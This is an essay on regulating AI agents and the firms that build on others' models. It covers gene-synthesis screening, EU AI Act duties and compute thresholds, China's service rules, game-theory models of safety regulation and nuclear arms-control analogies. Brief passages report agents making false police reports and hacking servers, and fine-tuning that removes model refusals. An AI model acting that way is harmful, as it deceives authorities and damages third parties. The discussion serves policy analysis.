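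In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Some of these failures came from suppliers that screened orders badly or not at all, which a legal duty to screen, with regular audits, could improve.

The other weakness is in the screening software. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a group led by Microsoft researchers, used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, on a computer only. Screening programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The updates took months of cooperation between competing companies, and screeners will need to repeat this work as design tools improve. A law that required one particular screening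 method would soon be out of date.

Automated laboratories carry out experiments that customers specify through software. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a harmless protein by 40%. A customer without much laboratory skill could also use such a service to buy some of the practical steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered the hard part of making a weapon. An operator can check the customer and the proposed experiment before the robots start, much as a DNA company does, but laboratories have no screening protocol as well established as the gene-synthesis consortium's.

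Most plugins, by contrast, read calendars, search documents and open tickets. Requiring a licence for every one would burden millions of people in order to control a few. The requirement would also be easy to avoid, since a connector can be a short program that any competent engineer or any coding agent can write.

Supporters of controls at this layer answer that only a small number of services need compulsory checks, mainly those whose effects are physical, irreversible or very costly. This is convincing for DNA synthesis, which has relatively few sellers and free screening tools, but less convincing for hacking, because an attacker can target almost any connected computer. The university server and the police form in Anthropic's report were ordinary websites that a rule for a few special services would not have covered. Better-secured software and narrower credentials would help against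 such attacks.

Where a short list does work, the seller of the service should have the duty. An agent with a web browser can use a DNA supplier's ordinary order page, so a rule about DNA plugins would miss it. A company that screens every order doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent sent it, or which model the agent used.

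## Legal duties for companies that build on someone else's model

Most services an agent can reach don't check their customers as carefully as DNA suppliers do, so preventing misuse depends largely on the company that wrote the code that runs the agent and connected its plugins. That company usually didn't train the model. Lawmakers have to decide which duties to give that company and which to give the model's developer, which knows the model better but may never hear of the product.

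### Model, system and user

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that companies make by adding parts such as a chat window. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

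The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is therefore the provider of the system but not of the model. One company can have several roles. Anthropic is the provider of both the model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, and it is also a deployer when its engineers use Claude Code at work.

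Model providers must document the model for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers in the systemic-risk tier must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. A system provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. Some uses are illegal, some require only a notice to the people involved, and high-risk uses will require risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most of a deployer's duties apply only when the system is high-risk.

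A provider's instructions and sales materials largely determine a system's purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 under which a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Makers of general agents will probably respond by excluding those uses in their terms, which is easy and does not change what the agent can do. A customer who ignores the exclusion may then take on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. CERRE also considers agents especially hard to classify because their purpose is harder to define.

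### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Under the Act, a modified model can count as a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

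For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup>. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations when the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> when it is not. If a base model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10<sup>26</sup> without becoming a provider, while a company that doesn't know can use only a thirtieth of that. Even that smaller amount would keep 750 H100 chips busy at full speed for more than seven weeks, which is far beyond most small firms.

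The Commission made the test relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It set a high threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This reasoning implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with little compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

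A company that passes the threshold only has to document its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified one is presumed to be in it too, so the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

Adding a scaffold or plugin cannot meet the one-third test because it involves no training. The Commission counts compute that directly updates the model's parameters and, for the systemic-risk tier, other compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as generating private training data. This part of the guidelines does not mention scaffolds, but a loop that calls an unchanged model adds nothing to either count. Compute the agent uses while running does not count either, because the Act's recital refers to computation before deployment.

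The Commission treats modifying a model and integrating it into a system as separate acts, and a scaffold falls under integration. There is a reasonable policy argument for counting some scaffolds as modifications, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of whether capabilities changed significantly, and Davidson and colleagues found that some additions improved capabilities more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But that argument is weak as a reading of the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

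The test also treats the same improvement differently depending on who makes it. When an upstream developer improves its own model after the main training run, the Commission considers it the same model, and a provider in the systemic-risk tier must keep assessing it. An outside company could make the same improvement with a few percent of the original compute and have no model-level duties. If the company fine-tunes through an API, it might not even count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the change.

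A company can become a model's provider without changing the model in one case. This happens when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model, and the company builds it into a product sold there anyway. A start-up with a simple agent could then owe the full set of model duties, possibly including those for systemic risk. The rule closes an obvious loophole, but the start-up may know very little about how the model was trained.

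### What the Commission has said about agents

The EU AI Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems therefore both apply. The Commission calls these views preliminary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported similar comments from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. Her officials were still assessing the risks.

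The most specific rules so far concern disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's final guidelines of July 2026, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that is unsure whether its agent will interact with people must make disclosure the default wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. An agent that interacts only with other machines does not need to disclose that it is AI, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

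An agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. The rule would have helped them only if someone had designed the agent to identify itself on web forms. It does nothing about an agent that breaks into a server, since the agent is not communicating with a person.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and border management. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that deadline and moved it to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Companies could hardly have complied without those standards, but the delay means that most of the Act's system rules will not apply to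 makers of high-risk agents for at least another year.

The delay may last longer for some products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the duties unless the design changes significantly. Agent makers often update their products, so this exemption might not last long, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model or adding a plugin would end it. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists "substantial modification" and responsibilities along the value chain among the topics on which the Commission planned further guidance.

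The same regulation added a ban that does not depend on the compute test. A provider may not sell an AI system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The seller of the product has this duty whether or not it trained the model. Lawmakers can therefore attach a duty to one dangerous ability of a finished system, but they have not done so for agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers.

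### Three ways to regulate downstream developers

Before the Commission published its test, Williams and colleagues studied this problem with the EU and UK in mind. They count writing a scaffold or changing the prompts as modifying a model, so their definition of a downstream developer covers far more people than the one-third test does. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others.

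They describe two ways in which these developers raise risk. One is to weaken the model's safeguards, which can happen by accident. In one study they cite, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets made models less safe. In another, researchers used OpenAI's API to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and the checks on their training data didn't catch it. The other is to make the model more capable, which may serve a good purpose but also help attackers.

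The upstream developer cannot predict every modification, and a downstream developer may not know how the model was trained or be able to repair it, so neither can manage the risks of modification alone. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification caused harm. They suggest this is because a causal link is hard to prove and because news reports focus on the misuse and seldom ask whether anyone had modified the model. Both explanations are plausible, but there would also be few cases if the risk were still small.

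Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous abilities or to report risks and incidents. A regulator could then act against whoever made the change. But these developers range from hobbyists to multinationals, and testing costs would burden a small firm much more than a large one. A firm with only API access may also find a problem that it cannot fix.

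Governments could instead require upstream developers to control what others do with their models, through safeguards or limits on certain modifications. Upstream developers are few and well funded, so this is the simplest option to enforce. However, they might protect themselves by forbidding useful changes. If their safeguards failed, the regulator might also have no power over the downstream developer responsible.

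The lightest approach is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, under which people can sue for harm, applies to downstream developers. This avoids new rules for thousands of harmless businesses, but Williams and colleagues think it may not be enough. A court usually has to decide what caused the harm, and the difficulty of establishing this, which also makes verified cases rare, would make many lawsuits hard to win. Compensation is also a poor remedy when a small company causes a disaster it could never pay for.

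They recommend that governments publish guidance for upstream and downstream developers now, and that any law on upstream developers require them to reduce the risks from downstream modification. Governments should also watch the downstream market and be ready to add targeted duties where downstream developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense because governments can see how much risk remains under the upstream duties before adding downstream ones. It works less well for open-weight models, because upstream developers have the least control over those after release.

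Direct duties would then need criteria that identify the few developers whose work could create unacceptable risk. Williams and colleagues argue that modifying a highly capable model is more likely to create such risk, and that access to the weights allows larger changes. They also warn that someone could make a weaker model dangerous by enhancing it. A criterion based only on the original model would miss developers who do this, and one based on training compute would miss nearly everyone who writes scaffolds. The Commission chose compute partly because a small company can check it easily. Testing the finished product would be much more relevant but also much more expensive.

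In aviation, one of the industries Williams and colleagues use for comparison, regulators sort modifications by their effect. An aircraft manufacturer obtains a type certificate for its design. Another company that wants to make a major change, such as converting a passenger jet into a freighter, needs a supplemental type certificate and must show that the changed aircraft still meets the safety rules. Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Minor changes go through a simpler approval.

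For AI, the equivalent question would be whether a scaffold or plugin appreciably affects a dangerous ability, however little computing it took to add. A calendar plugin would be a minor change, but a plugin that launches attacks on live machines might not be. Aviation regulators can classify modifications this way because they have detailed standards and relatively few modifications to review. An agent's scaffold may change every week, and there is no agreed measure of how much extra hacking ability is too much.

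### China's rules on public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that offers such a service through an app or an API has the same responsibilities whether or not it trained the model. Companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

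Providers are responsible for the content their services produce. They must stop illegal output and correct the cause. If they discover a customer using the service for illegal activity, they must restrict or end that customer's access, keep records and report the activity. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

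A company whose product calls another company's filed model usually faces lighter requirements. It can register the product with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and must display the model's name and filing number. According to the regulator, 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, and 105 products built on filed models had registered locally that year.

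This gives the Chinese authorities a record of which public product uses which model, which European authorities lack for ordinary agents. But the assessment concentrates on content. A technical document published for it in 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inaccurate answers. A tool that broke into a stranger's network would not obviously fail if the reports it wrote were politically acceptable. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons, but it is voluntary. The exemption for private use also leaves out anyone who builds an agent at home and does not offer it to others.

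### One small firm under both sets of rules

Suppose a six-person firm sells an agent that looks for security flaws. The agent uses a leading model through an API. The firm has written a loop that lets the model keep trying until something works, and has added a plugin that runs test attacks against a copy of the customer's software. The firm does not train any models, and any business can sign up online. The table sets out the main duties, assuming that the model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier and that the Chinese version of the service counts as public.

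| Party | EU AI Act | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for the firm, test it and reduce systemic risks | Complete the national filing for its own public service |
| Firm | Support staff in learning about AI, and disclose the agent to people it deals with | Use a filed model, register the product, control its content and act against illegal use |
| Customer | Support staff in learning about AI | None, unless it offers a service to the public |
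| Separate plugin author | None, unless the system is high-risk | None, unless it offers a service to the public |

The European duties on the firm are light because it provides a system for an ordinary purpose. A customer's engineer chatting with the agent probably knows that it is AI, but if the agent posts questions to an outside developer, that developer should be told that it is an agent and who sent it. The firm may also have to mark the agent's output as AI-generated, though Mayer Brown describes a possible exemption for strictly technical material that stays among a few professionals in one company.

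The firm would have more duties if it sold the agent for a high-risk purpose, such as keeping a power grid operating safely. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points to a provision of the Act on companies that supply tools, services or components for high-risk systems. If a separate company wrote the plugin, the provision would require it to agree in writing with the firm on what information and technical access it will give the firm. Authors who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt.

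Under either set of rules, nobody has to test this particular agent for dangerous hacking ability before the firm sells it. The model's developer has to consider the scaffolds and tools it can reasonably foresee, but it may not foresee a loop that a small firm has tuned for one kind of attack. The firm knows exactly what it built but has no duty to test it. It also doesn't have to report serious incidents under the AI Act, since that duty covers high-risk systems and the most advanced models. Other laws still apply, including criminal laws against hacking. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products that contain software, but it mainly protects those products from attackers and does little to stop customers from using them to attack others.

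Supervision is divided as well. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise OpenAI's Codex. If the small firm's agent used the same OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise the model, but a national authority would supervise the agent. If the agent caused harm, the two authorities would have to share information to work out whether the model, the loop or the plugin was at fault.

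While the firm uses an API, the developer's filters and monitoring cover part of the gap. If the firm ran published weights on its own servers instead, it would lose those checks, but its duties under the AI Act would stay much the same. A similar Chinese firm offering a public service would still have to use a filed model and act against any illegal use it discovered, so the Chinese rules are better on this point.

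Requiring a firm that builds on another company's model to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests might cost more than the product earns. A cheaper duty would be to tell the model's developer which tools the firm has added and what the agent can now do, so that the developer can test unusual combinations of tools. The developer could require this by contract without waiting for a law. If the model's weights are published, however, there may be no contract in which to require it, and the firm or a public body would have to be responsible for testing.

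## What happens when only one layer is regulated

A new duty for the small firm could also change how much safety work the model's developer does, since each company considers the other's safety work when deciding on its own. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to work out when this reaction makes a product less safe. In their game, each player makes the choice that benefits it most, given how it expects the other to respond. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

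### How the game works

The generalist, G, trains a general-purpose model and brings its safety to a level b<sub>0</sub>, at a cost of c<sub>0</sub>·b<sub>0</sub>². The specialist, D, adapts the model for a particular market and can raise safety further, to b<sub>1</sub>, at a cost of c<sub>1</sub>·(b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub>)². Because the costs are squared, each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The finished product earns r·b<sub>1</sub>, so customers pay more for a safer product. G receives a share d of that revenue and D gets the rest:

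- G's payoff = d·r·b<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>·b<sub>0</sub>²
- D's payoff = (1 − d)·r·b<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>·(b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub>)²

Before anyone invests, a regulator can set a minimum for b<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> or both. G then moves, followed by D. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

The simplest case sets c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub> and r to 1 and splits the revenue evenly. With no floor, adding x units of safety earns D 0.5x and costs it x², so its profit is highest at x = 0.25, regardless of how much safety G has added. G faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

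Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 on D alone. The product already meets it, so G could carry on as before and keep 0.1875. But if G invests nothing, D can no longer stop at 0.25, because the law requires 0.49. D would receive 0.245 and spend 0.2401 (0.49²), leaving it 0.0049. That is slightly better than leaving the market, so D makes the whole investment. G receives 0.245 and spends nothing. Compared with before, G loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and safety falls to 0.49.

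The fall is small because the floor is close to the old level. With this even split, G prefers to invest nothing when the floor is above 0.375, because half the floor is then more than 0.1875. A floor below 0.375 would change nothing, but a floor of 0.4 would cut safety by a fifth.

With safety floors of 0.5 on G and 1 on D, neither company can leave safety to the other. Without the floors, G would invest less than 0.5 and D would stop at 0.75. The product earns 1, and each company receives 0.5, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25. Safety is double what it was without rules, and both companies earn more.

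G and D could not have reached this result through a promise alone. Once G had invested 0.5, D would get a payoff of 0.3125 by investing only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it honoured the deal. G's payoff would then drop to 0.125, so G would not invest 0.5 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for it.

The same formulas give the outcome of a strong floor on D alone and of a floor on G alone.

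| Floor | G invests | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on D | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on G | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor of 1 on the downstream specialist (D) alone produces as much safety as floors on both D and the model developer (G). G invests just enough to keep D from quitting, and D earns no profit. Once D's floor is high, adding a floor on G mainly changes who pays for safety. That still matters, because a specialist with no profit would quit over any cost that the game leaves out, and many downstream developers are small.

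A minimum safety requirement on G alone raises safety, and Laufer and colleagues report that it never backfires. In the example, D adds 0.25 whatever G does, so all of G's extra effort goes into the product's safety. But G bears the cost, while D gets half of the extra revenue for no extra work. If the regulator required more than about 0.68 from G, G would abandon the product, so a rule on G alone can't raise the product's safety above about 0.93.

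### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this form, as long as G and D both get some of the revenue, some floor on D below the unregulated level of safety will lower safety. G makes the same trade as in the example. When the floor is only just below the unregulated level, G loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to it, and saves a substantial cost. The range of harmful floors is wider when G takes a larger share of the revenue.

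However, a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because D has to meet it to sell anything. At worst, it could drive a company out of the market.

The problem remains even if the companies renegotiate the revenue split after they learn of the rule. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, they choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff, which gives G nearly 88% of the revenue. G then invests 0.245, almost what it invested without the rule, but final safety is still 0.49.

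A fuller version of the game lets both companies invest in performance and safety. Laufer and colleagues solved it for 105,651 pairs of floors, with revenue split evenly. Weak floors that fell mainly on D lowered safety, while a separate group of floors on both companies raised both payoffs. The researchers also ran 49,686 games with different revenue splits and three ways of bargaining over the split, and found that floors could backfire under all three. They prove that in this version some floor on D backfires whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a floor, provided that work on one doesn't make the other much more expensive. A floor can't lower safety if the companies would have invested in none without it.

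### A reply from a different model

The main challenge so far is another theoretical paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Safety depends on how much safety training data the provider and each firm collect, and the provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's task. In this model, a weak minimum safety requirement on the downstream firms changes nothing, and a stronger one never reduces the provider's investment. A minimum requirement on the provider may lead the firms to do less, but total safety does not fall.

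Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. How the provider gets paid probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider receives a fixed share of revenue no matter who did the safety work. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, and a firm that has to do more safety work itself will pay less for access. The provider therefore loses some of its fees if it cuts back, which makes leaving the work to its customers much less attractive.

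Which account better fits the market depends on the customer. A large bank can point to the safety work it has to do when bargaining over the price of a model, but a six-person firm that pays the published price per token mostly can't. Competition between providers also matters because a specialist could move to a safer model, but both papers concentrate on a single provider. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a working paper on rivalry between AI developers that favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, but how a developer and its customers divide the work is a different problem.

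Nobody appears to have tested the backfire against data from a real AI rule. A test would require figures on what developers spent on safety before and after a rule that applied only to their customers, and companies rarely publish them. Laufer himself writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

### Where the assumptions fail

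Both papers treat safety as a single quantity that either company can add to. In practice, neither company can manage the risks alone, as Williams and colleagues argued about modified models. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a medical company that builds software on a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes.

If D can't do G's part of the job, the effect could go either way. D might refuse to build on a careless developer's model because it could never pass the safety test, and G would then have to keep investing. Or the test might cover only what D controls, such as the accuracy of the summaries, and miss a weakness in the underlying model. The product could then pass even though its real safety had fallen by more than the game predicts. The game also assumes that D can only add safety, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge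 in a footnote.

Both papers also make the strong assumption that regulators enforce the rules and developers fully comply. In the 0.49 example, D keeps only 0.0049 if it obeys, but would keep 0.0625 if it ignored the rule and added its preferred 0.25. It therefore has a strong incentive to cheat unless the penalty is large and likely. If it did cheat, safety would be 0.25, half the unregulated level. A generalist that expected some cheating would cut its own investment by less, but weak enforcement of a weak rule could still be worse than either paper allows.

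The game leaves out malicious users. D wants a safe product because customers pay for it, whereas someone planning a break-in wants the safeguards gone. That person can also avoid D's product by writing a scaffold and calling G's model directly. The safeguards they face are then closer to b<sub>0</sub> than to b<sub>1</sub>, and the floor of 0.49 on D cut b<sub>0</sub> from 0.25 to zero. Laufer and colleagues did not design the game for this case, so the numbers are only suggestive, but they make a floor on G look much more valuable. A floor of 1 on D alone leaves b<sub>0</sub> at 0.293, while the pair of floors raises it to 0.5.

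Real developers are unlikely to cut their safety work to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI kept filters on their models that annoyed paying customers, partly because a disaster in any company's product would damage them too. The game leaves out this concern. It also leaves out victims, and a hacking agent's victims are usually not its customers, so the market may pay for very little protection against misuse. Where it pays for none, a downstream rule can't backfire, but there is also no upstream effort for the rule to build on. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and deals with smaller errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice.

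A developer that publishes its model's weights for free receives no share of most users' revenue, so d is zero. In the game, G then invests nothing in safety, with or without a floor on D, and the theorem does not apply. A licence like Moonshot's, which requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, might restore some revenue and therefore some incentive to invest. Without that revenue, only a rule that applies to G before release makes G invest at all.

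### What a regulator can still use

The claim that any weak downstream rule does harm does not hold in general, because it depends on how companies pay for AI models. The advice to consider how the other company will respond still holds, and it has support outside these two economic models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* draws on the economics of accident law, in which a party that bears none of the loss tends to do too little to prevent it. This reasoning does not depend on a particular cost formula, and it applies equally to model developers and plugin makers.

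A minimum standard for the upstream developer is the safer place to start, since it does not lower total safety in either model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe American proposals for independent evaluations and for testing advanced models before deployment, which would apply to the upstream developer. Nothing in the game suggests that these requirements would backfire, though they would leave the specialist's contribution unchanged.

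Regulating both layers can still backfire if both rules are weak. In the worked example, with floors of 0.1 on G and 0.4 on D, G's best choice is to invest exactly 0.1, which gives it a payoff of 0.19, and safety falls to 0.4. Legislators run this risk if they write current good practice into law to avoid a fight with industry, because floors slightly below what companies already do are the kind that backfire in the game.

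A modest rule can still be worth having for reasons outside the game. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* says that weak rules may lead to stronger ones but may also persuade people that the problem has been dealt with, and it finds the evidence unclear. Rules that only require disclosure differ from a safety floor, and could let a regulator see whether a developer was cutting back on safety. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives third-party safety audits as an example of what a developer might drop, and a regulator could check whether those audits were still being done.

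In the EU, the delayed duties for high-risk systems will come closest to a minimum safety standard that applies only to downstream firms, at least where the underlying model is below the systemic-risk tier. Whether these duties weaken anyone's safety work will depend largely on whether the technical standards require more than careful firms already do.

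## Treaties that ban a weapon with or without its carrier

In arms control, governments have been choosing between regulating one layer and regulating both for nearly sixty years. The main nuclear treaties of the 1960s banned the weapon but not its means of delivery, or carrier. The later conventions on biological and chemical weapons also ban carriers designed for those weapons.

### The separability test

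The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967) bars its parties in Latin America and the Caribbean from testing, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and from letting anyone else store or deploy them on their territory. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics suited to war. Anything that transports or propels the device is not part of the weapon "if it is separable from the device and not an indivisible part thereof".

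A bomber is separable from its bomb because it drops the bomb and flies home. A gun that fires nuclear shells is separable too, but the casing of the shell is not. Missiles are harder to classify. Technicians can usually take the warhead off a cruise missile in a workshop, but in flight the two stay together until they explode. Article 5 doesn't specify whether the missile must be separable in the workshop or in flight. If removal in a workshop is enough, which seems the natural reading, a country could build long-range missiles without breaching the treaty.

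Earlier drafts had counted delivery vehicles as nuclear weapons. In 1966 the negotiators adopted a shorter definition that left them out and that they considered technically better. The change also suited the region's air forces, since Peru and Venezuela already flew Canberra bombers, a type that Britain had armed with nuclear bombs. It suited the treaty's inspections too, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track uranium and plutonium through a limited number of plants and do not need to count aircraft.

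The definition left out missiles such as the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres that Argentina worked on with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. Argentina had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and ratification would not have affected the missile. Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s under heavy American pressure, backed by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among missile exporters.

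States also disagreed about which devices the treaty bans. Article 18 allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if they comply with the rest of the treaty. Brazil held that it could therefore make nuclear explosives for large engineering works. The United States replied that such a device would also work as a weapon, so Article 5 would cover it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and allied aircraft

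The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and now applies to nearly every country. The five nuclear powers it recognises may not transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over either, and the other parties may not receive or make them. Because the ban covers every nuclear explosive device, a country cannot avoid it by saying that a device is for peaceful explosions. The preamble includes eliminating the means of delivery as a goal, but the articles against the spread of nuclear weapons do not mention delivery, and the treaty does not define a nuclear weapon.

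American and Soviet officials worked out privately what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would mean for carriers. Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) reconstructs their talks mainly from government records. Alberque worked at NATO but wrote in a personal capacity, and he defends the alliance's position. In September 1966 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the treaty should deal only with what was prohibited, and only with warheads, not delivery systems. In *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967), the US Department of State used a similar formula to reassure West Germany and other allies.

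On 28 April 1967 the United States gave the Soviet delegation its written answers to four questions from allies. In the first answer, the United States took nuclear weapons to mean "bombs and warheads", so delivery vehicles, and control over them, could be transferred to any recipient as long as no bombs or warheads went with them. Alberque found that the Soviet side received the answers without comment and did not raise them in later negotiating sessions.

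This protected an arrangement that NATO had built since the 1950s. Allies could own aircraft, artillery and missiles made to deliver American warheads, and could train their crews to use them. The warheads stayed in American custody, and nobody could fit them to a carrier until the US president released them. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany from controlling nuclear weapons. In return for leaving the existing arrangement alone, it got the United States to give up a planned nuclear force owned jointly by NATO members.

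The arrangement still exists. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026), an article that strongly opposes the practice, reports about 100 American B61-12 bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Those five countries and Britain take part with dual-capable aircraft, which can drop either ordinary or nuclear bombs.

If the treaty had counted such aircraft as nuclear weapons, the United States could not have sold them to its allies. It could hardly have sold modern bombers to anyone else either, because countries with no nuclear role often fly the same types of aircraft. The Netherlands, which trains to carry American nuclear bombs, and Australia, which does not, both fly the F-35A.

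### The dispute over nuclear sharing

Because the treaty clearly omits carriers, critics of NATO's practice focus on the bombs. Many governments contend that placing American bombs in Germany or Italy is already a transfer, and that joint planning gives the hosts some control. NATO replies that a transfer requires control to pass to the host, which does not happen in peacetime. If war came, allied pilots could drop the bombs, but according to the 1967 answers, the treaty would no longer apply by then.

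Anna Hood, a lawyer at the University of Auckland, had always read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as banning nuclear sharing. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), she tested the arguments on both sides against the rules for interpreting treaties and concluded that the treaty neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids stationing, training and joint planning. The word "transfer" in the treaty can mean moving an object or handing over possession of it.

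The negotiating record does not settle the matter, because governments understood the text differently. Czechoslovakia praised the treaty for leaving no loopholes, while India complained that it ignored the stationing of weapons abroad and the training of foreign troops. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 countries had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about that interpretation. Alberque's history is good evidence of what Washington and Moscow understood, but their shared interpretation does not bind the other signatories.

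Hood concluded firmly that the treaty forbids the wartime hand-over. The treaty has no exception for war. A country facing an emergency can withdraw, but it must give three months' notice. In 1985 the parties also agreed on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". American and Soviet negotiators had accepted in 1966 that the treaty would not hold in a general war, but their private understanding is a weak basis for an exception. NATO's legal position is therefore weakest when an American bomb goes onto an allied aircraft.

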